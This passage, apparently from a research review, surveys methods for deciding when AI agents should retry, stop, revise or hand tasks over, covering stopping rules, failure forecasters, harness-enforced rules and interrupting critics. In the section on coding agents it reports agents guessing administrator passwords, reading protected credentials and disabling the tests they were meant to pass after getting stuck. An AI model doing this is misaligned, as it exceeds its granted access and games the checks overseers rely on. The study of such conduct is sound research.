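Small errors in the predictions for hopeless problems can do this much harm. Suppose the predictor gives a hopeless problem a 1% chance per attempt and correctly gives another problem 50%. The seventh attempt at the second problem adds only 0.8 percentage points, because the first six have probably solved it. The predicted gain on the hopeless problem starts at 1 point and falls so slowly that this problem would receive 25 attempts before the other received its seventh. Damani and colleagues avoided this by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving every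 problem in a group the same budget.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) examined how accurate such predictions have to be. The gain p(1 − p)^k is largest when p is 1/(k + 1), so a fourth attempt is most useful on problems with a 25% chance of success per attempt. Giving the most attempts to the hardest problems, as at least 13 published methods do, therefore works badly when many problems are nearly hopeless.

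Bae used stored attempts and a verifier to simulate different ways of dividing a budget of 16 attempts per problem. A policy that used a related model's success rate on each problem raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Without information about individual problems, no policy beat cycling through the unsolved ones, as Meir and colleagues' proof would suggest. For new problems, Bae tried predictors that need little compute, such as features of the text, difficulty ratings from a language model and attempts by smaller models. On the hardest sets, these added at most 1.7 points, far less than records of past attempts at the same problems did.

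### Stopping when another answer isn't worth its cost

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, forecast the gain without training a predictor. They adapted the Pandora's box problem, in which each box holds a random prize and has a fee to open. The rule is to stop when the expected improvement from the next box is less than its fee.

Suppose each new answer gets a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and we deduct 0.02 from the final score for each answer generated. If the best score so far is b, the next answer beats it with probability 1 − b, and by (1 − b)/2 on average when it does, so the expected improvement is (1 − b)²/2. This is 0.045 at b = 0.7, which justifies another answer, but only 0.005 at b = 0.9. The expected improvement equals the deduction at b = 0.8, so the best policy is to continue until an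 answer scores above 0.8. This takes five answers on average and gives an average score of 0.9, or 0.8 after deductions. The best fixed number of answers, six, gives an average of only 0.74 after deductions.

In practice nobody knows the distribution of scores in advance, and a good score on one prompt may be a poor one on another. Kalayci and colleagues' program estimates the upper end of the distribution from the answers it has already generated. The estimate is optimistic by design, so that a few poor answers don't end the search too soon. In tests with four language models, two reward models and 200 prompts, the program matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15% to 35% fewer. The reduction was largest for the strictest quality targets.

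*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar method generated up to 80% fewer answers than always generating 32. On mathematics problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.0% with an average of 6.5 answers and 55.2% with 32. However, a smaller fixed number might have achieved much of that reduction. Kalayci and colleagues compared their method with a smaller fixed number, which is a harder test.

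The trained forecast and the stopping rule are closely related. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, replace each score with the share of fresh answers that would score lower. All values are equally likely on this scale, as in the example above, whatever scale the reward model uses. They point out that Manvi and colleagues' forecast estimates the same quantity, apart from ties. Ignoring ties, stopping at a forecast of 0.92 is the right policy if the smallest expected gain that justifies another answer is 0.08²/2, or 0.0032, on this scale. Training lets the model make this estimate after a single answer, whereas BEACON needs three scored answers before it can start.

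Generating answers one at a time also keeps users waiting. Jacobson and colleagues therefore allow at most two batches of answers. They make a second batch less likely if the first was slow, because the second will probably be slow too. They have tested this only in simulation.

### When to stop revising

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to revisions. In its experiment, a model repeatedly rewrites a program to make it faster and use less memory. A program scores 0 if it fails its tests and up to 1 if it passes them efficiently. The harness keeps the best version so far, so a bad revision wastes money but can't lower the score.

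Researchers had three commercial models revise programs for 50 tasks over ten rounds, then fitted a curve that predicts the next score from the current one. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, and the expected gain shrank as the score rose. They proved that when gains shrink in this way, the best policy is to stop once the score reaches a threshold that is the same in every round. If a perfect score is worth 10 cents and a round costs 1 cent, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5, another round is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the score by more than 0.1.

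On 50 other tasks from the same benchmark, this policy did better after costs than an earlier adaptive method and than stopping after any fixed number of rounds from one to six. This held for all three models and all four values placed on quality.

The curve uses only the current score, so a program that has failed its tests for eight rounds gets the same forecast as one that has failed once. But repeated failure is usually evidence that a task is hard, as the earlier calculations with mixed tasks showed. If the threshold is above zero, this policy uses all ten rounds on every task that the model can't solve.

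### Learning from the record of failures

Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RetryRoute*, based their forecast on this evidence. Their system chooses between image editors, not language models, to handle requests to edit images. After a judge model rejects an edit, the system can try the same editor again, switch to another or give up.

Across six editors, a retry after a failure succeeded only 17% to 53% as often as a first attempt. RetryRoute estimates the chance that a retry will succeed from how often the next attempt worked on past requests where the same editors had failed the same number of times. It then works out the best plan for the remaining attempts, given their costs.

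On one benchmark, the fastest editor had a 14% chance of success after one failure, and each attempt took about 16 seconds including the judge's check, or 110 seconds per success. A stronger editor had a 44% chance but took 50 seconds, or 114 seconds per success. A second try with the fast editor was therefore about as good as switching, but a third would have taken twice as long per success.

RetryRoute's success rate averaged 2.8 points above the best of 11 earlier methods at the same cost. Cui and colleagues also ran the same planner with first-attempt success rates, ignoring the failures. Using the failures raised the success rate by 0.4 to 5.6 points in five comparisons with one group of editors, but made no difference or slightly lowered it in three comparisons with another group. The forecasts remained accurate on new types of edit and on other benchmarks, and RetryRoute kept its average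 lead when trained on only 5% of the records.

Edits that passed only after a failed attempt were less trustworthy. A second judge confirmed 51% to 75% of them, compared with 84% to 93% of those that passed on the first attempt. This is likely with an imperfect verifier, because the requests left after several failures are mostly hard ones. The verifier in Iyengar's example accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of attempts are right, 79% of the answers it accepts are right, but if only 5% of attempts are right, that share falls to 32%. A model trained on such verdicts will overstate how often late retries succeed.

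### Forecasting the effect of changing the agent

An agent that keeps failing may need a change to its code more than another attempt. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) builds on HyperAgents, a system in which one agent does tasks and another rewrites the code of both. Testing each new version takes many task attempts, so the paper adds a forecaster that predicts the results before testing.

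The forecaster is a program that calls a language model. It reads the current agent, its past results and the proposed change, then predicts the outcome on each task. If the predicted average is below the current agent's score, the rewriting agent sees the forecast and may revise its proposal once. The system then tests the new version regardless of the forecast. Every five versions, the rewriting agent edits the forecaster's code and instructions based on the forecaster's past errors. The system adopts the edited forecaster only if it predicts the next five results better than the old one.

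Across four kinds of task, the final forecasters had 8.7% to 24.4% lower prediction error than the initial ones on a fixed set of early changes. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because the edits could have used the results of those same changes. In a fairer test, which used only changes made after each edited forecaster was written, the edited forecaster did better in 19 of 28 cases. The forecasts therefore probably improved, but not reliably with each edit.

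The forecasts were still useful. On 166 programming tasks not used in development, agents produced by Xie and colleagues' system had a success rate 13 percentage points higher than the initial agent's, compared with 5 points higher for HyperAgents. With equal token budgets, the system's advantage during development was about 11%. Revising every proposal worked better with the forecast than without it, so the extra revision doesn't explain the whole gain.

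To test whether the forecaster had learned anything general, Xie and colleagues took one developed on paper reviewing and robot reward design and used it for grading mathematics. The resulting agents correctly graded 4 more of the 100 test solutions than agents developed with a new forecaster. These results are medians of five runs, so the evidence for transfer is modest.

### Whether the gain is learnable, and at what cost

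The methods differ in how much they know when they make the forecast.

| Method | What the forecast uses | What it learns from | Test on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | The question | Many graded attempts per question | Separate predictor for each kind |
| Manvi and colleagues | The question and a full or partial answer | Pairs of answers with reward-model scores | From user prompts to GSM8K |
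| Kalayci and colleagues | Scores of the answers so far | Nothing in advance | No training to transfer |
| Hammar and colleagues | The current test score | Ten rounds on each of 50 tasks | New tasks from the same benchmark |
| Cui and colleagues | Type of request and failures so far | Records of past attempts | New types of edit and other benchmarks |
| Xie and colleagues | The agent, its history and the proposed change | Test results of earlier changes | From reviewing and robotics to grading |

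A model can learn to predict the gain from another attempt, at least on tasks similar to those in its training data. Most of these methods predict the average gain for a given type of task, score or history of failures. Only Manvi and colleagues' method uses the answer itself to predict whether a fresh attempt would beat it, and the evidence for it comes from one small model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, tested a related ability in an artificial task. A learner predicts labels using simple rules and can accept a penalty to consider more complex ones, which is worthwhile only if the future gain exceeds the penalty. Small networks learned when to accept it using only their final scores, without being shown the correct decisions. Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had no such training. Three of them could weigh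 a stated gain against the penalty when they reasoned at length. When the gain wasn't stated, only one model finished its reasoning, and it failed to estimate the gain. So the ability seems learnable from outcomes, but ordinary training didn't provide it in models of this size.

The effort and expense of collecting training data vary widely. Hammar and colleagues' 500 rounds with Claude Haiku 4.5 would have cost about $5. Manvi and colleagues needed only two short answers per prompt, but also relied on a reward model that other researchers had trained on about a million preferences or ratings. Xie and colleagues needed up to 60 task attempts for each new version of a programming agent, though their system would have tested each version anyway.

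For an agent that works for an hour on each attempt, 1,000 pairs of attempts would take 2,000 hours of running time, plus the grading. Records from normal use don't require extra runs and may be enough if a verifier ends the work at the first success, as in RetryRoute. Without a verifier, the developer also has to run second attempts at answers the agent would have kept, because of the selective labels problem. The labels also apply to only one model. After an upgrade, some tasks that used to be hopeless will be worth retrying, so the developer will have to collect at least some of the data again.

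## Whether agents act on their own judgement

A forecast is useful only if the agent acts on it. In Barkan and colleagues' contract game, the models mostly acted on their forecasts. Agents that use tools over many steps are less consistent, and often continue with an approach after concluding that it isn't working.

### A search tool that stops working

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave seven agents a search tool and made it fail in known ways. The agents answered HotpotQA questions, each with its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. They had eight actions per question, including the final answer. When the tool failed, it returned an unrelated paragraph. Depending on the run, it failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, started failing at the third result, or never failed. An agent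 would therefore do badly in some runs if it always gave up at the first bad result or if it never gave up.

After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. They discarded the reply, so it couldn't influence the run. Every model whose judgements they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When they first saw a paragraph they needed, most models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time.

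The agents rarely stopped because of these judgements. After calling five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they nearly always searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered one. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right using what it already knew. Three small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) were right 15% to 17% of the time when forced to answer, compared with at most 7% when they carried on.

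Continuing may have been reasonable, because the prompt didn't mention the limit of eight actions or say that a missing answer counted as wrong. The agents also couldn't have known that the tool never recovered after five failures in these runs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also asked the three small models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. The estimates were inaccurate. Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, while Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. The models also often didn't follow their own estimates. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at only 267 of 2,443.

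### Comparing decisions at the same step

If a tool fails from the start, the number of useless results rises with every step. An agent that stops because of those results therefore looks the same as one that stops only because many steps have passed. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues compared decisions at the same step after different histories.

Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one history it judged all five useless, and in another it judged the second useful and the last three useless. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should answer more often after the first history. The score, Δ, is how often the agent answers after the first kind of history minus how often it answers after the second, averaged over steps. If an agent answers 40% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, Δ is +0.30. An agent that always stops at the sixth action scores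 zero. An agent that waits for the deadline also scores zero, because the score leaves out the final action.

Δ was negative for all four open models tested without help, ranging from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative score can be reasonable, since an agent that found something useful earlier has more to base an answer on. In a separate statistical model that accounted for this, each further useless result lowered the three small models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so the agents still weren't responding to the accumulated failures.

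The table shows how two of the small models did when the prompt or the harness changed. Success is the average over the six patterns of failure.

| What the researchers added | Llama-3.1-8B success | Llama-3.1-8B Δ | Qwen3-8B success | Qwen3-8B Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.3% | −0.02 | 44.8% | −0.06 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 26.9% | −0.19 | 42.3% | −0.32 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 31.2% | −0.10 | 46.4% | −0.20 |
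| Permission, a budget and a price per call | 31.7% | −0.17 | 45.8% | −0.19 |
| Permission and a written stopping rule | 26.7% | +0.09 | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| A running count of useless results | 26.6% | −0.14 | 42.6% | −0.15 |
| A stopping rule enforced by the harness | 32.8% | +0.37 | 47.4% | +0.33 |

Success rates alone can't show why an agent stops. Qwen3-8B did about equally well with a stated budget and with an enforced rule, although Δ was negative with the budget and positive with the rule. The difference in stopping behaviour became clear when Zhang and colleagues doubled the budget to 16 actions. With the budget stated in the prompt, the small models typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth when a tool was failing, making about twice as many calls without succeeding more often. Under the enforced rule, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B still answered at the sixth action.

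### Written rules and enforced rules

Giving the agents more information mostly changed when they stopped, not what made them stop. When allowed to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B often gave up too soon, answering before it saw a real result on 55% of questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures. When told their budget, the small models gave 51% to 79% of their answers to failing-tool questions on the last action. Deducting 0.05 points per call, with a correct answer worth 1 point, made little further difference to them.

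The agents had a written rule to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. The agents also ignored the count when the harness wrote it into the conversation and asked them to weigh continuing against answering, so losing count doesn't explain why they broke the rule.

Under the enforced rule, the harness removed the search tools once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, so the agent could only answer. This design guarantees a positive Δ but not higher success. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With a tool that never worked, Haiku's success rose from 0% to 38%.

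This gain didn't require the agent's own judgement, since a simple program that checked how many of the question's words appeared in each result worked about as well. Random "useless" signals, given as often as the model's own, also helped somewhat, though the model's own judgements beat them by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The harness needed a reasonably accurate signal and a rule for acting on it, but producing the signal could take very little compute.

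Haiku had a higher success rate when its prompt stated a budget and price than when a rule was enforced. On 200 questions, its average success was 51.8% without help, 56.1% with the written rule, 61.1% with the enforced rule and 66.3% with the stated budget and price. The runs with a budget and price had an advantage because the researchers had by then fixed a formatting problem that affected a few percent of the earlier runs. There was also no sign that Haiku used the evidence to decide when to stop. Still, a designer who cares only about correct answers might prefer to state a budget and price.

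Enforcing the rule can also lower success rates. The threshold of five failures was suitable for tools that recovered after at most three. When the tool recovered after exactly five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41.0% to 19.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 42.7% to 29.0%. Choosing a threshold therefore requires predicting how likely a failing tool is to recover.

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without prompting. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start than if it had failed only from the third result (95% confidence interval 5 to 18). It answered 69 of 100 questions where the tool never worked. But it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions that triggered the enforced rule in a separate run. With enforcement, its success rate on these broken tools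 rose from 40% to 51%, but its average gain of 2.2 points across all six failure patterns wasn't statistically significant.

More reasoning didn't reliably produce this behaviour. It made Qwen3-32B give up sooner whether or not the tool was going to recover. When the tool was permanently broken, the model answered 97% of questions in its reasoning mode, compared with 11% without reasoning. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model in reasoning mode answered 47% of questions before getting any real result.

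### Coding agents that can't finish the task

A coding agent may hit an obstacle it cannot remove. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, created such obstacles in 102 software repair tasks. In one task, the code folder is read-only and belongs to the system administrator. Once an agent has had an edit refused, checked who owns the folder and failed to change its permissions, it has enough evidence to conclude that somebody else must restore access.

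The researchers wrote a card for each kind of obstacle, listing the observations that counted as sufficient evidence. A program then found the step at which each agent had collected them. They tested eight models in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

When the task needed outside help, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average between the seventh and eighth steps. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and used all 80 steps in 34.0% of runs. They could have ended the run honestly at any time by submitting their work marked as unverified.

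In some of the later calls, agents guessed administrator passwords, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such call that Chen and colleagues detected came after the evidence was sufficient. Gemini 3.5 Flash made at least one such call in 18% of these runs.

Adding a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, cut the share of runs that used up their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The average number of calls agents made after they had sufficient evidence fell to 17.5. Agents collected this evidence no earlier than before, so the change came from how they acted on it. The effect varied a lot between models. Kimi K2.5 used up its budget 73 percentage points less often, while the two GPT-5.6 models had never used up theirs even without the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help in only 20% of the runs that needed it.

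This study gives less direct evidence than the search experiment that agents ignored their own judgement. The cards define when an agent has seen enough, but the researchers didn't ask the agents whether they thought they were stuck. An agent might have seen all three signs of a locked folder without concluding that the folder was locked. The new instructions may also have helped agents interpret what they saw.

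Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness for Qwen3-Coder-30B. When it detected a telling pattern of failures, it reminded the agent to review what was still possible and offered a partly completed request for help. The agent still decided whether to ask for help. On 102 new tasks with obstacles that needed outside help, the agent asked for it in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%. A script then removed the obstacle and let the agent continue, and the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Success on tasks without obstacles barely changed.

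A reminder helped here, whereas a running count didn't help the search agents. One possible reason is that the monitor also suggested what to do next. But in most runs where the agent needed help, it still didn't ask for it.

Agents can also stop too early. In ten runs with the help tool, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up without writing anything, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls.

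### Repeating a strategy that has failed

Sometimes an agent should try a different method instead of stopping or repeating itself. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied this in terminal agents, which work by typing commands. They took tasks that an agent had solved and changed something the solution depended on. For example, they made a directory read-only but left the agent able to restore access. The instructions stayed the same and the tasks remained solvable.

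Seven models attempted 140 of these altered tasks five times each. GPT-5.5 then labelled every step. A step counted as a retry if it repeated a failed strategy or varied it superficially without changing the assumption that had failed.

| Model | Runs with at least one retry | Chance that a retry followed a retry | Success on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 9% | 74.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 18.1% | 6% | 74.7% |
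| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.4% | 10% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 50% | 61.9% |
| Grok-4.20 | 40.7% | 45% | 35.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 27.8% | 40% | 29.4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 28.1% | 35% | 23.6% |

The middle column shows how often a model that had just repeated a failed strategy did so again on the next step. For GPT-5.4-mini, this was 50% of the time. If that chance stayed constant, its series of retries would last two steps on average, compared with 1.1 for GPT-5.5. The three models that coped best with the changes rarely retried twice in a row, though most of them repeated a failed strategy in more than one run in six.

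Stronger and weaker models detected problems at similar rates. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised something unexpected in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of runs and overcame the obstacle in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20. In the step immediately after investigating the cause, GPT-5.5 applied a fix 71% of the time and retried 5% of the time, while Grok-4.20 applied a fix 31% of the time and retried 14% of the time.

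Grok often didn't know what had gone wrong, so some of its difficulty came before the decision to act. The labels also make it hard to separate a model's willingness to change strategy from its skill at doing so, because a change counted only if it worked. The judge could see whether each run had succeeded, which may have influenced its labels. The judge model had also helped create the tasks, and the researchers kept only tasks that it could solve.

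### Leaving a good program alone

Strong agents don't always do too much. In *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to predict the winners of Japanese horse races. They forecast 324 races over ten race days, and after each day they saw the results and could revise their program. The researchers also ran each agent's first program, unchanged, on the same races to measure the effect of the revisions.

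The study tested 29 model configurations, with five runs each. None of the nine highest-ranked configurations did significantly better or worse than its frozen copy. The top two, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol, never revised their programs. Among the other seven, revision changed the average score by between −0.001 and +0.009. A score of zero means giving every horse the same chance. GPT-6-Astra scored 0.523, which means it typically gave the winner about 1.7 times that chance.

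Of the 20 lower-ranked configurations, seven improved significantly and three got worse. Most improvements came from correcting overconfidence. Kimi-K3 gained 0.354 on average. In one of its runs, a revision lowered the average probability of its top picks from 54% to 29% without changing the picks. The declines came from reading too much into limited data. Qwen3.5-9B used 13 programs per run and lost 0.304.

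Xie and colleagues argue that the strongest agents were right to leave their programs alone, since one day produced only 24 to 36 results, too few to distinguish a real weakness from bad luck. That is plausible, but the comparison with frozen copies can't confirm it for the top two agents. They never revised their programs, which therefore stayed identical to the frozen copies, so the effect of a revision is unknown. The researchers also didn't ask the agents to predict how much revising would help. The agents may have predicted that it wouldn't, or they may simply have tended to leave working code alone.

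The result shows that agents don't always persist. One difference from the search and coding experiments is that agents here could stop by keeping the program, which was an easy default. An agent stuck on a broken tool or a locked folder has to abandon its task to stop.

### Putting the decision outside the model

If an agent's judgement is informative but the agent doesn't act on it, the harness can use the judgement to make the decision. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) built such a harness in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They call it metacognitive because it uses a model's assessments of its own thinking. They had found that models' confidence was related to whether their answers were right, but the length of their reasoning didn't consistently follow their confidence. This fits the exams described earlier, in which models did little to ration their thinking across questions.

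The harness works as follows:

1. Before solving a problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is to know the answer, without doing any working.
2. It solves the problem, then rates its confidence in the answer and gives a reason.
3. A rule combines the two ratings and decides whether to trust the answer or try again.
4. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons for doubt, but not the earlier working.
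5. If there are several attempts, a separate model call reads the workings and answers, without the ratings, and selects one.

The researchers fitted the rule on 100 separate problems with known answers. Fitting sets the threshold for a particular model, so the rule can allow for constant overconfidence. Hiding the earlier working is meant to prevent the anchoring that Verma found.

On 1,859 questions covering expert knowledge, programming and problems with images, the harness raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9%, using an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and having a model combine them gave 53.7% accuracy. The harness cost $0.78 per question, compared with $1.42 for the four combined attempts and $0.29 for a single attempt.

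### How much of the gain comes from forecasting?

The harness selects which questions to retry, makes extra attempts, passes information about earlier attempts to later ones, and picks the final answer. Cao and colleagues removed or replaced these parts one at a time on 100 questions.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 44.0% | 1 |
| Full harness | 47.0% | 2.58 |
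| Retries at random, same average number | 45.7% | 2.58 |
| Always four attempts, later ones see nothing of earlier ones | 45.0% | 4 |
| Retries see the full earlier working | 40.0% | 3.09 |
| Always four attempts, highest confidence wins | 44.0% | 4 |

The full harness gained 3 points over a single attempt. Random retries accounted for 1.7 of those points, leaving 1.3 points, or about one question in 100, for choosing which questions to retry. The confidence interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%, so the experiment is too small to show that the forecast improved accuracy. The researchers didn't report a test with random retries on the full set of questions, where the gain was much larger.

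At least one attempt was right on 62.2% of questions with the harness and on 60.5% with four independent attempts. This difference accounts for 1.7 points of the harness's 3.2-point lead. If both methods had the same limit of four attempts, early stopping can't explain this difference, because fewer attempts mean fewer chances to find a right answer. Information passed on from earlier attempts could explain it, and so could luck. The other 1.5 points came from losing fewer right answers at the final selection. Early stopping may have contributed here by leaving some right first answers as the only candidates.

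The forecast's clearest benefit is therefore that the harness needed fewer attempts. But the rule predicts only whether the current answer is right. The harness retries doubtful answers without a prediction of whether another attempt will help.

That assumption worked reasonably well on these questions. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% when Sonnet had low confidence in its first answer and from 36% to 55% when it had medium confidence. With high confidence, it fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. But the low-confidence group had the most wrong answers to correct, and the net gain was 31% of the initial errors in that group and 30% in the medium one. Confidence helped identify where the errors were, but was almost no help in predicting which group's errors were easier to fix. Kumaran and colleagues found the same with Gemma's trivia answers.

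Confidence ratings also did not help to choose between attempts at the same question. They varied more than five times as much between questions as between attempts at one question, and always taking the highest-rated of four answers was no better than making a single attempt. The harness therefore hides the ratings during selection.

The method may not suit many models. Cao and colleagues examined nine, and only Sonnet 4.6 passed all their checks on whether a model's confidence ranked its answers well and matched its accuracy. They reported results with the harness only for that model.

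### Leaving control with a model

A fitted rule can choose only between stopping and trying again, but a long task offers more options. An agent writing a proof might check one doubtful step, repair it, or abandon the whole approach. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) leave this choice to a language model called the controller, which assigns tasks to other models, called workers.

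Before each assignment, the controller updates a short summary of what the run has established. It then proposes possible next steps without information about the remaining budget, so that it doesn't rule out ideas too soon because they would use a lot of it. Next, it judges which proposal justifies the budget it would use. Finally, it writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results to include. It might include none for a worker making a fresh attempt. The controller's own calls count towards the budget.

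For comparison, the researchers built a direct-control agent with the same workers and budget, in which the model read the full history and chose each action in a single call. On ProgramBench, which requires agents to reconstruct existing programs, GPT-5.5 passed 71.5% of tests with the four-stage controller and 63.7% with direct control. OpenAI's Codex scored 58.0%. Across three models and four benchmarks, the controller scored higher than direct control in all 12 comparisons, with average gains of 3.6 to 4.2 points per benchmark.

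The extra deliberation helps mainly on long runs. With small budgets it could lower the score, because it used up calls that the workers needed. The controller kept improving at larger budgets, after direct control had levelled off. The budgets were equal only in the number of model calls, which can differ in length and price.

These results suggest that a strong model can manage its own retries better when it makes the decision in a separate step. Asking for such a decision wasn't enough for the small search agents. Dahal and colleagues tested much stronger models, and their controller also worked from a short summary instead of the full history and could look up earlier results. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

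It also doesn't show that the controller forecasts well. The controller gives a written judgement of what each option is worth, not a probability, and the researchers didn't train it on the outcomes of past choices. Testing its forecasts would mean running the proposals it rejected as well as the one it chose. A fitted rule like the one for Sonnet 4.6 is easier to check, because it makes a definite prediction every time.

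## Interrupting, abstaining or handing over

A harness that predicts a failure can interrupt the agent and make it reconsider, or hand the task to a person or a stronger model. Sometimes the agent should not act at all. If a retry would repeat a payment or a message, someone has to check whether the original payment or message went through.

### Interrupting a run

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model as a critic that predicts at each step whether an agent's run will fail. On tasks outside its training set, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94. They then let it interrupt agents built on three models, up to three times per run. If the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a general warning.

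They tested both kinds of interruption, each with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence. The table shows the best of these four versions for each model, on 100 HotpotQA questions and 202 household tasks from AlfWorld.

| Model | HotpotQA, no critic | HotpotQA, with critic | AlfWorld, no critic | AlfWorld, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
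| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic lowered MiniMax's success rate on HotpotQA by about 26 points and left GLM's unchanged. Its only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on AlfWorld, where nearly every run failed anyway. On a third test, 30 GAIA tasks that require web searches and other tools, every version lowered every model's success rate.

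To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues compared the same tasks with and without the critic. A recovered run fails without the critic and succeeds with it, and a disrupted run does the reverse. Recovered and disrupted runs correspond to repairs and damage in revision, and as in revision, there is a net gain only if the first outnumber the second.

In one disrupted run, Qwen first gave the right answer, "gweilo", to a question about a Cantonese slang term. After three interruptions it gave Chinese characters instead, which counted as wrong. In another, it had identified the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*, but the interruptions led it to search until it ran out of steps. This happened often to MiniMax, which gave no answer in 46% of HotpotQA runs with the critic, compared with 3% without it. A harness that kept the agent's first answer as a fallback might have avoided much of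 that loss.

Vasudev and colleagues traced all the disrupted runs to interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was about to finish correctly. They recommend banning interruptions that early. Some harm may remain, because Qwen still scored only 53% on HotpotQA when the critic had to wait until after the fifth step. But that is a loss of four questions in 100, which could be chance.

### A pilot before deployment

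Vasudev and colleagues suggest running about 50 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. In their AlfWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time without the critic. Interruptions recovered 12% of the failing runs and disrupted 56% of the successful ones. At those rates, interrupting helps only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time without the critic (0.56/(0.12 + 0.56)). Since 89% is above this threshold, they predicted a gain, and the full test confirmed it.

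The pilot worked, but it used little data. Its figures are consistent with 150 runs, of which only 16 succeeded without the critic, and the critic disrupted 9 of those 16. The true disruption rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The pilot showed a gain of 4.7 points, while the best version gained 2.8 in the full test. Rates from one kind of task may also be wrong for another, as the difference between HotpotQA and AlfWorld suggests.

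### How much could a perfect critic add?

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated that if the critic interrupted only runs that were going to fail, success on HotpotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. The gains are small because most failing runs still fail after an interruption. Running the agent twice in full and always choosing the better result would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, but this requires a perfect way to choose.

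These limits apply to the simple interruptions in the experiment, which didn't tell the agent what was wrong. Feedback that names a specific defect has worked better in other studies. Vasudev and colleagues tried replacing the warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model. This raised Qwen's score from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without the critic, and lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%. An explanation may be no better than a warning if the model writing it can't identify the problem.

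### A high AUROC can hide a poor monitor

Vasudev and colleagues conclude that accurate prediction isn't enough to prevent failures. But their critic seems to have been much less accurate in use than an AUROC of 0.94 suggests. In one set of 100 HotpotQA runs with Qwen, it interrupted 78 tasks three or more times, although the agent failed only 42 of the 100 without it. The success rate was 51% with the critic and 49% with interruptions at random steps at the same overall rate.

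One possible reason is that the critic recognised hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it gives all runs of the same task the same score, so its AUROC within either task is 0.5 and it can't help decide which of that task's runs to interrupt.

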